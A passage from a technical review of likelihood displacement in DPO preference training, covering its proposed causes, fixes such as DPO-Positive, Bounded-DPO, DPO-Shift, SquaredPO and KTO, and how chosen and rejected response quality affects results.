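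They tested the idea by training GPT-2 small to label short messages as positive or negative. In one version, the chosen and rejected responses were the single words "Positive" and "Negative". Other versions added "sentiment" or "sentiment based on my judgement" after the label. The chosen response became more likely only in the one-word version. Its probability fell in the others, and fell further with the longer ending. A token-by-token comparison of gradients matched the theory. The gradients for "positive" and "negative" pointed in opposing directions, while those for some of the shared words were almost identical.

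The experiment is small and its responses are artificial. Its value is that it changes only one thing at a time.

### Training on a single prompt

Earlier work had blamed displacement on models that were too small, interference between many training examples, or the supervised fine-tuning that comes before DPO. To rule out these explanations, Razin and colleagues trained on one prompt at a time, with one-token responses. The prompts, from the Persona dataset, asked whether a given statement was something the model would say. After brief supervised fine-tuning, they ran 100 steps of DPO on a randomly chosen prompt, with beta at 0.1, and repeated this for up to ten prompts per setting. They discarded runs in which the loss rose at any step.

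| Model | Pair | Largest fall of the chosen token | Gaining tokens with a different meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.96 to 0.27 | none |
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 to 0.01 | "Yes", "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 to 0.77 | none |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 to 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 to 0.03 | none |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 to 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

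Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. The largest fall in the table, Llama-3-8B's drop from 0.99 to 0.03, was benign because the probability moved to lowercase "yes", with or without a leading space (the model treats the two versions as separate tokens). Catastrophic cases occurred when the chosen and rejected tokens had similar meanings.

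Razin and colleagues prove that in this one-token setting, the tokens that gain most are those whose output vectors best match the difference between the chosen and rejected tokens' vectors. "No" and "Never" share a negative meaning, and subtracting one vector from the other removes much of it. In all six settings, most of the difference was at right angles to the chosen token's own vector. For "No" over "Never" in Gemma-2B, the part along the chosen vector had a length of 0.16, and the part at right angles had a length of 3.14. Training in that direction therefore raises the probability of "No" very little and can easily raise that of other tokens.

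The figures in the table give the largest drop between any two moments of a run, not the drop from start to finish. In Llama-3-8B, "Yes" had gained 0.53 on average by step 5, so 0.99 was a peak and not the starting point. The chosen token's probability also rises and then falls in the three-token example. In four of the six settings, the chosen token was more likely after 100 steps than at the start.

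The catastrophic cases were partly temporary too. When OLMo-1B learned to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "Yes" rose by 0.40 on average in the first five steps. By step 25, that probability had shifted to a lower-case "no". A developer who stops training early could still end up with a model that is more likely to answer "Yes", but these runs don't show the model settling on the opposite answer.

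These results rule out the older explanations as necessary causes, since an 8-billion-parameter model showed the effect when trained on one prompt. Razin and colleagues also saw it in models that had skipped the supervised step, and with Azar and colleagues' IPO, which also constrains only the gap between the two responses. The chosen response's probability fell less under IPO in most settings, but for OLMo-1B the probability of "No" still fell from 0.88 to 0.01.

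### A score for similar pairs

For responses of many tokens, the hidden vectors matter as well as the output vectors. Each position in a response has its own hidden vector, from which the model predicts the next token. Let $S_c$ be the sum of these vectors over the chosen response and $S_r$ the sum over the rejected one. Razin and colleagues define the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score as

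$$\mathrm{CHES}=\langle S_c,S_r\rangle-\|S_c\|^2$$

This is the condition for gradient entanglement with hidden vectors in place of gradients. A high score means that the model represents the two responses similarly, and predicts a larger fall in the chosen response's likelihood. The score approximates an exact expression that multiplies each pair of hidden vectors by a coefficient. Razin and colleagues set all the coefficients to 1 after finding that more than 69% of them were positive on average. The approximation takes only one pass of the data through the model, with no training.

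They tested the score on two general preference datasets, UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm. They ranked the pairs by score, took groups of 512 from five points across the ranking, and trained a fresh copy of the model on each group. On UltraFeedback, the higher a group's score, the more the likelihood of its chosen responses fell, without exception. In the lowest-scoring groups, it rose. So DPO doesn't always make both responses less likely, and the choice of pairs can determine whether it does.

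Two simpler measures failed to predict the fall: the similarity of the final hidden vectors alone, and edit distance, which is the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other. Two answers in a general dataset seldom differ by a single word, and the model can represent them in much the same way even when they share few words. The edit distance result therefore need not conflict with the sentiment experiment, in which shared words caused the fall.

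The score partly reflects response length. Nearly all inner products between hidden vectors are positive in current models, so a longer rejected response adds more positive terms to the score. High-scoring pairs tended to have longer rejected responses, and low-scoring pairs tended to have longer chosen ones. Razin and colleagues therefore divided by length when they later used the score to filter data.

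### When refusal training reduces refusals

Razin and colleagues then tried to make two chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, refuse more unsafe requests. They used about 370 training requests from the SORRY-Bench benchmark. Each model wrote two responses to every request, and a judge model marked refusals as better. The chat models already refused most requests, so for more than 70% of them both responses were refusals. For those pairs, a reward model chose the better response.

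After DPO, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates on unseen requests fell by similar amounts. Making one refusal less likely had apparently made refusals in general less likely, including the preferred ones, and the models complied instead.

The study compared three remedies. The first added a supervised fine-tuning term to the loss, which directly raises the likelihood of the chosen response. The second replaced the data with pairs from a range of other models, each containing a refusal and a compliant answer. The third kept only the 5% of the original pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. The supervised term prevented the drop, but filtering raised the refusal rate more.

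With filtering, the average log probability of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's chosen responses still fell by 27.7, compared with 48.1 under plain DPO. With the supervised term it rose by 28.6, yet filtering gave the better refusal rate. Safety depended on whether the lost probability went to other refusals or to harmful answers, which can't be determined from the fall in the chosen response's probability alone.

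Filtering also left only about 18 pairs, and one pass over 18 pairs is far less training than one pass over 370, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of similarity. The benefit held when up to 15% of the pairs were kept and disappeared beyond that. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, accept that similar pairs cause trouble but object to discarding them, because they may still contain useful comparisons.

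Such pairs are common where a model already does well. Lan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems*, gives the example of two good answers with rewards of 0.95 and 0.91 out of 1. DPO treats this near tie like any other preference.

### The squeezing effect

In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) propose that lowering the rejected response's probability can itself make the chosen response less likely. When training lowers the log probability of a token, the gradient raises the logit of every other token in proportion to its current probability. A token with probability 0.90 gets fifteen times the boost of a token at 0.06. The most likely token therefore gains probability, and when it is far ahead, the remaining tokens lose probability even though their logits also rise. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect.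 It is stronger when the rejected token was already unlikely.

The third column of the table below shows one such step on four tokens with separate logits. The rejected token's probability was only 0.01 before the step, but the leading token's probability rose by almost 0.06, with most of the gain coming from the other two tokens.

| Token | Start | After pushing the rejected token down | After also pushing the chosen token up |
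|---|---|---|---|
| Leading | 0.90 | 0.957 | 0.821 |
| Chosen | 0.06 | 0.028 | 0.149 |
| Other | 0.03 | 0.013 | 0.027 |
| Rejected | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.003 |

The last column adds DPO's upward push on the chosen token, and the squeezing effect disappears. Pushing the chosen token up lowers the other logits in proportion to their probabilities, which exactly offsets the boost they get from pushing the rejected token down. Razin and colleagues therefore object that displacement can't occur in the simple setting where Ren and Sutherland prove the squeezing effect.

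The objection is correct for the position at which the two responses diverge. After that, the model predicts the next token of each response from different preceding text. DPO makes tokens more likely when they follow the beginning of the chosen response, and less likely when they follow the beginning of the rejected one. The two effects no longer cancel exactly, so some squeezing can remain. Ren and Sutherland note that the effect becomes more complicated when both pushes and whole sequences are involved.

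They trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 preference pairs. For 500 of the prompts, they also tracked the probabilities of many other responses, such as rewordings of the chosen and rejected answers. All of these probabilities fell during DPO. Rewordings of the rejected answer fell faster than rewordings of the chosen one, so the downward push on the rejected answer did spread to similar text.

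To find out where the probability had gone, they measured the log probability of the model's most likely token at each position in the chosen responses. The total rose from −113 to −63, so the model was giving much more probability to its top tokens, whether or not they matched the chosen response. This is good evidence that the distribution narrows, as expected from the squeezing effect. It is weaker evidence that squeezing makes the chosen response less likely, since other causes could also narrow the distribution. The runs also made eight passes through the data, where one is usual.

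Ren and Sutherland's remedy is a stronger test of whether unlikely rejected responses cause the squeeze. If so, making these responses more likely before DPO should reduce it. Ren and Sutherland therefore fine-tuned the model on both the chosen and the rejected responses, then ran DPO as usual. The probability of other responses fell more slowly. After four passes of DPO, the resulting model's answers beat those of the standard recipe 69% of the time with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% of the time with Claude 3. After six passes, the Claude 3 figure was down to 54%.

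### How the explanations fit together

Gradient entanglement is the most general of the three accounts. It follows from the DPO gradient for any model and any small step, but it doesn't identify which responses gain probability. The analysis of output and hidden vectors explains what makes the inner product large, and in the one-token case it predicts where the probability goes. The squeezing effect instead predicts that probability moves to outputs that were already likely under the model.

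They also disagree about which data is more likely to cause displacement. Ren and Sutherland expect more of it with off-policy pairs, because a rejected response from elsewhere is often one to which the model assigns low probability. In the refusal experiments, however, training on the model's own responses made the chosen responses much less likely, while training on pairs from other models, which clearly contrasted refusing with complying, made them more likely. The learning rate was also five times lower for the second dataset, so the source of the data may not fully explain the difference. Still, the first result shows that displacement doesn't require off-policy data. The groups of UltraFeedback pairs are better evidence that similarity causes displacement, because they came from one dataset and had the same training settings.

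Later work has supported both sides and has not settled the question. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) measured the effect of one DPO step on one pair. The chosen response became more likely, the rejected one became less likely, and the likelihood of an independent third response hardly changed. But responses similar in meaning to the chosen one also became more likely. The paper suggests that this spillover may cause displacement. The result also fits the pattern in which the chosen response becomes more likely at first and less likely later.

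*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) supports the squeezing account for models that process images and text. It attributes the effect to "easy negatives", rejected responses that the model already separates well from the chosen ones. The pair weight is small in these cases, but according to the paper it is often not small enough to suppress the rejected response's large, noisy gradient. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the analysis to Group Relative Policy Optimization, a reinforcement learning method that scores several answers to the same prompt against each other. For this method, it proposes a score for identifying harmful tokens before an update. If this is right, such problems come from lowering the probability of responses in general and aren't specific to training on pairs.

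*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, a 2026 conference paper, treats the squeezing effect and likelihood displacement as the same thing. The proof by Razin and colleagues is a good reason to distinguish them, since squeezing on its own can't lower the chosen response's probability in the simplest case. A derivation in *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) accounts for both. When the rejected response loses probability, how that probability is split between the chosen response and its strongest competitor depends on how likely each was initially and how similar their gradients are.

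### Pairs of mathematical solutions

Correct and incorrect solutions to the same problem are plausible candidates for displacement because they share so much text. One of the ten UltraFeedback pairs with the highest CHES scores for Llama-3-8B consisted of two solutions to a word problem about the price of two birdhouses. The chosen solution reached the right answer, $32, in 210 tokens. The rejected one restated the same facts, set up a series of mistaken proportions and ran to 425 tokens.

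Razin and colleagues classify DPO's poor results on mathematics in earlier papers as catastrophic displacement. They reason that only a few responses to a math problem are correct, so almost any probability the chosen response loses must go to a worse one. This holds for the final answer but less clearly for the whole solution, because a correct solution can be written in many ways, and a model that gives less probability to one may give more to another. A fall in the chosen solution's log probability is therefore a warning sign, but finding out whether it did any harm requires measuring the accuracy of the model's new answers.

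## Can the loss be changed to keep the chosen response likely?

Researchers have tried to prevent likelihood displacement by adding a term for the chosen response, limiting the effect of the rejected one, replacing the KL penalty, or scoring each response separately. Most of these changes keep the chosen response more likely, but this doesn't reliably improve the model's answers.

### Anchoring the chosen response

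Pal and colleagues proposed an early fix, DPO-Positive, in 2024. They linked DPO's failures to pairs whose responses differ by only a few tokens. Mathematical datasets contain many such pairs.

Mao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *As Simple as Fine-tuning*, explain why the pair weight gives little protection here. In their example, two solutions differ at one point, where the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.8 and the wrong one 0.05. The model favours the correct token, but the gap between the log probabilities is only 2.8. If the two tokens started out equally likely and beta is 0.1, the margin is 0.28 and the pair weight is 0.43, so DPO still updates the model almost as strongly as it did at the start, when the weight was 0.5. A larger beta would make the weight shrink sooner, but pairs with less in common would then get too little training.

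One response to this diagnosis is to change the data. *Self-Explore* (2024) pairs each correct solution with the incorrect one that differs from it most. DPO-Positive instead changes the loss, by subtracting a penalty from the margin whenever the chosen response falls below its original probability:

$$-\log\sigma\big(\hat r(y_c)-\hat r(y_r)-\lambda\max(0,\,-\hat r(y_c))\big)$$

The setting $\lambda$ controls the strength of the penalty. Above the original probability, the penalty is zero and the loss is the same as DPO's. Below it, the upward push on the chosen response is $1+\lambda$ times as strong as the downward push on the rejected one. The penalty therefore stops the chosen response from falling far but gives it no extra reason to rise. (The usual abbreviation is DPOP, which *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) uses for a different method.)

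Pang and colleagues anchor the chosen response by adding the ordinary supervised loss, divided by the response's length:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}-\alpha\,\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{|y_c|}$$

They tested Llama-2-70B-Chat with and without this term, using the same pairs and setting $\alpha$ to 1. The table gives accuracy in percent after one round of training. ARC-Challenge is a set of multiple-choice science questions.

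| Training | GSM8K | MATH | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 12.5 | 77.8 |
| Imitating the chosen solutions | 65.2 | 16.8 | 79.8 |
| DPO | 61.8 | 12.4 | 82.8 |
| Imitation, then DPO | 60.3 | 10.5 | 83.5 |
| DPO with the added term | 73.1 | 17.7 | 84.8 |

On GSM8K, the combined loss did better than either part alone. It also beat training on the two parts one after the other, so the model benefits from continuing to imitate correct solutions during DPO. Three more rounds with fresh samples raised its accuracy to 81.6%.

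Preventing displacement may not be the main reason for the gain. On GSM8K, plain DPO made the chosen solutions less likely, and the added term reversed this. But on MATH, the log probabilities of the chosen solutions rose slightly under plain DPO, and the model still did no better than before training. Imitation alone accounted for 4.3 points of the combined loss's 5.2-point gain on MATH.

The added term requires a suitable value of $\alpha$. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, point out that DPO's push fades as the margin grows but the added term's push does not, so training turns into imitation. For a version of the term that isn't divided by length, they calculate that with beta at 0.1 and $\alpha$ at 1, the added push on the chosen response is at least ten times DPO's. With the same values in the length-divided version above, the added push on a 300-token response starts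 at about a fifteenth of DPO's and overtakes it only when the pair weight drops below about 0.03.

### Limiting the rejected response

Cho and colleagues propose Bounded-DPO, which limits how much a fall in the rejected response can reduce the loss. It replaces the policy's probability for that response with a mixture of the policy's and the reference model's. In terms of the probability ratios $r_w$ (chosen) and $r_l$ (rejected), the loss is

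$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\log r_w-\beta\log(\lambda r_l+1-\lambda)\big)$$

With $\lambda$ at 0.5, the second bracket can't fall below 0.5, however unlikely the rejected response becomes. At a beta of 0.1, the rejected response can therefore add at most 0.07 to the margin. Any further increase in the margin has to come from making the chosen response more likely.

This also limits how far the chosen response's probability can fall. The loss starts at $\log 2$ and stays below that only while $r_w$ is greater than $\lambda r_l+1-\lambda$, so the chosen response must keep more than half its original probability. This guarantee applies to a single pair whose loss falls at every step. With many pairs, the average loss can fall while the loss on some pairs rises.

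The drawback is that Bounded-DPO soon stops learning from the rejected response. Its push to lower that response's probability starts at half the strength of DPO's and shrinks roughly in proportion to the probability itself.

Cho and colleagues compared four losses on Qwen2.5 models. For mathematics, they trained on UltraInteract, a reasoning dataset, and tested on GSM8K. For instruction following, they trained on UltraFeedback and tested on IFEval, which has 541 prompts.

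| Loss | GSM8K, 0.5B model | IFEval, 0.5B model | IFEval, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 27.45 | 25.25 | 72.73 |
| DPO-Positive | 29.04 | 26.46 | 72.46 |
| DPO with an added likelihood term | 26.91 | 25.95 | 73.53 |
| Bounded-DPO | 29.95 | 27.15 | 74.28 |

Bounded-DPO scored highest on all three tests, but the margins are small and each figure comes from a single run. On GSM8K, it solved only 33 more of the 1,319 test problems than DPO did. Both of the older fixes scored below plain DPO on one of the tests.

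The added term helped greatly in one GSM8K experiment, but in another, training with it did slightly worse than plain DPO. The models differ enormously in size, which may be part of the reason. Pang and colleagues also caution that their pairs came almost entirely from the model being trained, and that the term may be unnecessary when the responses come from elsewhere, as they do in a ready-made dataset like UltraInteract.

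DPO-Shift, by Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, multiplies the implicit reward of the rejected response by a factor $f$ between 0 and 1:

$$-\log\sigma\big(\hat r(y_c)-f\,\hat r(y_r)\big)$$

The factor $f$ weakens the downward push on the rejected response relative to the upward push on the chosen one. In the earlier example of gradient entanglement, where the gradients have lengths 3 and 5 and a cosine of 0.8, lowering $f$ helps the chosen response but widens the gap between the two log probabilities by less. A plain DPO step ($f=1$) lowers the chosen log probability by $3C$ and widens the gap by $10C$. If $f$ is 0.75, the chosen log probability doesn't change and the gap widens by $6.75C$. If $f$ is 0.5, the chosen log probability rises by $3C$ and the gap widens by only $3.5C$.

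Yang and colleagues prove that this trade-off arises whenever the inner product of the two gradients is positive but no larger than the squared length of the rejected response's gradient. On UltraFeedback, with a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, they found that the inner product was positive for 71% of pairs and below the squared length for 82%. They also tried making $f$ slightly larger than 1. At 1.05, Llama 3 8B soon produced unreadable text.

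They then scored the models on MT-Bench, where GPT-4o rates answers from 1 to 10. For Llama 3 8B, plain DPO scored 6.51. DPO-Shift scored 6.74 with $f$ at 0.9 but only 6.12 at 0.5, the strongest shift they tried. For Qwen 2 7B, no fixed value of $f$ beat DPO's 6.88, although raising $f$ gradually from 0.95 to 1 during training gave 7.04. MT-Bench has only 80 questions, so differences of one or two tenths of a point mean little. The drop at 0.5 is clearer and appeared in both models.

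### Changing the penalty

Other penalties from the same family, the $f$-divergences, can replace DPO's KL penalty. An $f$-divergence applies a function $f$ to each response's probability ratio $r$ and averages the results over the reference model's responses. (This $f$ is unrelated to the factor in DPO-Shift.) For the KL divergence, $f(r)=r\log r$. With another suitable function, the implicit reward becomes $\beta f'(r)$, where $f'$ is the derivative of $f$.

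*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences* traces displacement to the point where $f$ is smallest. For the KL divergence, $f(r)=r\log r$, which is smallest at $r=1/e$, or about 0.37, so the penalty on a single response is lowest when it has lost almost two thirds of its original probability. This does no harm in the full KL divergence, because the lost probability must go to other responses, which are penalised too. But the DPO loss contains only the responses in the dataset. The paper proves that the same loss also follows from an objective that penalises changes to those responses alone. The best policies for that objective cut every response in the dataset to at most 37% of its original probability, provided that some response outside the dataset has at least as high a reward.

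Avoiding this requires a function with its minimum at 1 or above. The paper chooses $f(r)=(\log r)^2/2$, which gives the SquaredPO loss:

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\,\frac{\log r_w}{r_w}-\beta\,\frac{\log r_l}{r_l}\right)$$

Because SquaredPO divides by r, the ratio of a response's current probability to its starting probability, it magnifies any fall in probability. With beta at 0.1 and the chosen response unchanged, the pair's weight drops to 0.1 once the rejected response is about ten times less likely. Under DPO, the rejected response would have to become 3.5 billion times less likely. SquaredPO also limits gains, because $\log r/r$ peaks at $r=e$. Raising the chosen response's probability by more than a factor of about 2.7, or about 0.3% per token over 300 tokens, doesn't reduce the loss further. The loss therefore keeps both responses close to their starting probabilities, which limits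 both what the model can learn from a pair and the damage that training on the pair can do.

The experiments fit this reading. The paper trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarise Reddit posts, and GPT-4 compared its summaries with those of the untrained model.

| Passes through the data | DPO win rate | SquaredPO win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 51.0% |

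SquaredPO prevented the collapse that DPO suffered with longer training, but its summaries, at about 51%, were hardly better than the original model's. After the usual single pass through the training data, the two methods scored about the same on two chat benchmarks, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2. The training settings were standard for DPO, so tuning them might help SquaredPO. SquaredPO reduced displacement but didn't eliminate it. Of the chosen responses that lost probability in the first pass, 4.2% kept losing it in every later pass under SquaredPO, compared with 99.6% under DPO. The paper proves that a minimum at 1 or above is necessary to prevent displacement, but not that it is sufficient.

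Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, keep DPO's penalty but apply it to more responses. They use the term likelihood underdetermination for the underlying problem, that the DPO loss fixes only the gap between the two log probabilities. Their analysis splits the loss in two. For a single pair with margin $m$,

$$-\log\sigma(m)=-\frac{m}{2}+\frac{1}{2}\log\frac{1}{\sigma(m)\,\sigma(-m)}$$

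The first part pushes the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected one down with constant strength. The second part is smallest when the margin is 0 and is the same whichever response people preferred, so it penalises differences between the two implicit rewards. Since it needs no preference labels, it can also be applied to responses outside the labelled pair. Guo and colleagues show that if it covered all possible responses, the loss would determine the probability of each one.

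This is impossible to compute, so Proximalized Preference Optimization (PRO) treats all the unlabelled responses as one. Their combined probability is 1 minus the total probability of the labelled responses. Any single long response has a tiny probability, so the combined probability is close to 1 under both the policy and the reference model, and the combined response's implicit reward stays near 0. Comparing each labelled response with the combined one therefore pulls the labelled response's implicit reward towards 0.

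Guo and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback and reported each method's best result over five values of beta. PRO scored higher than DPO on IFEval (29.0 against 19.2) and AlpacaEval 2 (20.2 against 18.4), but slightly lower on ARC (61.3 against 61.8). PRO adds a setting for the strength of the penalty, and results can depend heavily on it. When they tested the version for unpaired responses on the Helpful and Harmless dataset with 99% of the good responses removed, its win rate was 6% at one value of this setting and 57% at another.

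### Dropping the pairs

Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) needs no pairs. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, label each response as desirable or undesirable and give it a value:

$$v=\begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta(\log r-z_0)\big)&\text{if desirable}\\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta(z_0-\log r)\big)&\text{if undesirable}\end{cases}$$

Training maximises the average value. Here $r$ is the response's probability ratio, and $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ set how much each kind of response counts. KTO is named after Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory holds that people judge an outcome as a gain or loss relative to a reference point. In KTO, the reference point $z_0$ is an estimate of the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model. Calculating the divergence exactly would require sampling from the policy, so KTO makes a rough, biased estimate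 by pairing prompts with responses to other prompts in the same batch.

Each response has its own weight, which is largest when $\log r$ equals $z_0$ and shrinks as $\log r$ moves away from it in either direction. This matters for pairs like the earlier example, where the chosen response had lost half its probability and the rejected one had become $10^{20}$ times less likely. The table shows how strongly five losses push on each response in that example, in multiples of beta. It assumes a beta of 0.1, responses of 300 tokens, and for KTO a reference point of 0 with both $\lambda$ settings at 1.

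| Loss | Upward push on chosen | Downward push on rejected |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| DPO with an added likelihood term ($\alpha=1$) | 0.044 | 0.011 |
| DPO-Shift ($f=0.9$) | 0.017 | 0.015 |
| Bounded-DPO ($\lambda=0.5$) | 0.5 | almost 0 |
| KTO | 0.25 | 0.010 |

KTO and Bounded-DPO, unlike DPO, still push the chosen response back up strongly. A drawback of KTO's separate weights is that if a desirable response becomes extremely unlikely, its weight fades and training ignores it. Ethayarajh and colleagues note that this helps when the label is wrong but can lead the model to neglect correct examples that are hard to learn.

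Zephyr-β-SFT, a 7-billion-parameter chat model, scored 39.0% on GSM8K before training on UltraFeedback, 40.0% after DPO and 53.5% after KTO. With only one response per prompt, which halved the data, KTO still reached 50.0%. UltraFeedback is a general dataset, so this result is weak evidence about training on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions. With Llama-7B, KTO still beat DPO after 90% of the desirable responses were discarded and the remaining ones were given more weight. There was no significant difference between the two methods on the smaller Pythia models.

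KTO doesn't guarantee that desirable responses stay likely. Ethayarajh and colleagues warn that desirable and undesirable responses both become less likely if the learning rate is too high. Guo and colleagues trained Pythia-6.9B with KTO on the Helpful and Harmless dataset and found that the model's average answer grew from 114 to 236 tokens during training, while its win rate dropped. In their Mistral-7B comparison, KTO beat DPO on IFEval and MT-Bench but lost on AlpacaEval 2 and ARC.

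### Does a likelier chosen response mean better answers?

Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) tested this most directly in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained Cohere's 7- and 35-billion-parameter Command R models using DPO, IPO and a third pairwise loss, with six settings of each loss. They then measured the likelihood of chosen responses that the models had not trained on, and used a reward model to compare the models' answers to 433 varied prompts with those of GPT-3.5 Turbo.

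Models that gave the chosen responses a higher likelihood did not consistently give better answers, and some gave worse ones. A curve fitted the results with about a quarter less error than a straight line, which suggests that the best likelihood is intermediate. Larger gaps in likelihood between chosen and rejected responses didn't reliably improve answers either, and with DPO and IPO, very large gaps were associated with worse answers after 1,000 steps. A higher likelihood was associated with better recall of facts, and a slightly lower one with more varied output. These are correlations across training runs, and a reward model is an imperfect measure of quality, but they are evidence against simply maximising the chosen response's likelihood.

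DPO-Shift shows a sharper contrast between the likelihood of chosen responses and benchmark scores. Yang and colleagues measured perplexity, the inverse of the geometric mean probability per token, on chosen responses from the test set. It was 19.0 for DPO and 4.5 for DPO-Shift with $f$ at 0.95, so DPO-Shift gave each token about four times the probability on average. Yet with the same $f$, DPO-Shift's MT-Bench score was slightly below DPO's for Llama 3 8B and equal to it for Qwen 2 7B. DPO-Shift did win a separate comparison, but there the judge saw the chosen response and was told to reward similarity to it.

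Razin and colleagues' refusal experiments support the same conclusion. Filtering by CHES score led to more refusals than adding a supervised term did, even though filtering left the chosen responses less likely. Mao and colleagues note that adding a likelihood term or removing similar pairs prevents collapse on mathematical data but often gives poor results on chat and question-answering benchmarks. The repairs may also seem better than they are partly because plain DPO was run with poor settings. In a 2025 comparison, carefully tuned plain DPO beat two of them.

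A decline in the chosen responses' implicit reward can also be misleading. *ACPO* (2026) describes training a vision-language model with DPO, during which this reward rose early and then declined. The paper treats the decline as displacement, but the reward ended at about +2, so the chosen responses were still more likely than under the reference model.

Shi and colleagues suggest watching the model's ten most likely next tokens instead. If the chosen responses lose probability while the distribution over those ten tokens becomes more even, the tokens of the chosen response are still competitive. If the distribution starts to become less even, probability is concentrating on other tokens. A fall in the ten tokens' combined probability is also a warning sign, because it means the model's output is becoming more random.

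## How much does DPO learn from the rejected responses?

DPO gives both responses in a pair the same weight, but the model may still learn more from one than from the other. The most direct test changes the quality of one response while keeping the other fixed. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, ran this test on Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model with supervised fine-tuning but no preference training. They collected five responses to each prompt and ranked them with a reward model. In some training sets, they kept the best response as the chosen one and varied the quality of the rejected one, while in others they kept the worst response as the rejected one and varied the quality of the chosen one.

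The table gives results for 41,633 prompts from UltraFeedback, averaged over three runs. In AlpacaEval 2, a judge model compares a model's chat answers with those of another model. The version used here corrects for the length of the answers.

| Chosen | Rejected | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | No DPO | 12.7 | 76.8 |
| Best | High | 33.6 | 79.0 |
| Best | Medium | 34.2 | 80.2 |
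| Best | Low | 34.5 | 80.8 |
| Best | Worst | 36.5 | 80.4 |
| High | Worst | 30.9 | 79.5 |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7 | 78.6 |
| Low | Worst | 25.8 | 79.3 |

Improving the chosen response from low to best raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by 10.7 points, while making the rejected response as bad as possible raised it by only 2.9. A smaller dataset, Open Assistant 2, showed the same imbalance. On GSM8K, however, scores varied by 1.8 points whichever response changed. The evidence that improving the chosen response helps more therefore comes mostly from chat, and the experiments used general response pairs, not pairs of correct and incorrect solutions.

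Improving the chosen response also widens the quality gap between it and the rejected one, so Pan and colleagues built more datasets to separate the two effects. Improving the chosen responses added 7.1 to 8.7 points on AlpacaEval 2 when the gap was nearly constant, while widening the gap added only 0.8 to 1.4 points when the chosen responses were identical.

The source of the rejected responses mattered more than their quality. When Pan and colleagues mixed in 10% of data whose rejected responses came from the model being trained, the AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 34.5 to 39.4. With low-quality chosen responses, the same change raised the score only from 25.8 to 27.7.

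### Do the chosen responses set a ceiling?

Pan and colleagues argue that DPO can't be expected to produce a model much better than its chosen responses. They base this on a formula for the policy that minimises the DPO loss. Let $p_c$ be the distribution of chosen responses and $p_r$ that of rejected ones, and suppose that the two responses in a pair are independent draws. The best policy is then

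$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{p_c(y\mid x)}{p_r(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

If beta is 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference model, $p_r$ and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ cancel, and the best policy reproduces the chosen responses, so it can be no better than they are.

In other cases the same formula has no such limit. Suppose answers are either good or bad, and the reference model gives a good one 50% of the time. The chosen responses are good 40% of the time and the rejected ones 30%, so both are worse than the model's own answers. A good answer beats a bad one in 28% of pairs (0.4 × 0.7), and a bad one beats a good one in 18% (0.6 × 0.3). With beta at 1, the odds of a good answer therefore rise by a factor of 28/18, or 1.56, and the best policy gives good answers 61% of the time. With beta at 0.1, the factor is raised to the tenth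 power, and the best policy gives good answers 99% of the time. Actual training moves toward this policy but stops well before reaching it.

Pan and colleagues also identify a case in which DPO learns almost nothing from the rejected responses. The chosen responses are fixed, and the current policy generates every rejected response during training. If beta is small, the DPO gradient is then close to that of supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses, plus a penalty for leaving the reference model. The rejected responses have little effect because a model's probabilities must add up to one. If training lowers the probability of each response as often as the model generates it, these updates cancel on average.

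Their experiment was consistent with this. On UltraFeedback, this form of DPO scored 37.6 on AlpacaEval 2 and 79.7 on GSM8K, against 35.8 and 79.5 for imitating the same chosen responses. But ordinary DPO, with the worst responses as the rejected ones, beat imitation on all five of the study's benchmarks, including IFEval, where it scored 77.4 against 74.1. Rejected responses can therefore add something when they differ systematically from what the model usually writes. The same is true of a model's own incorrect solutions, because a program selected them for being wrong, so the pushes no longer cancel.

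### Learning from two weak responses

In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) propose that a preference pair can improve a model even when imitating the chosen response would make the model worse. In their view, the improvement depends on the difference in quality between the two responses, which they call the delta.

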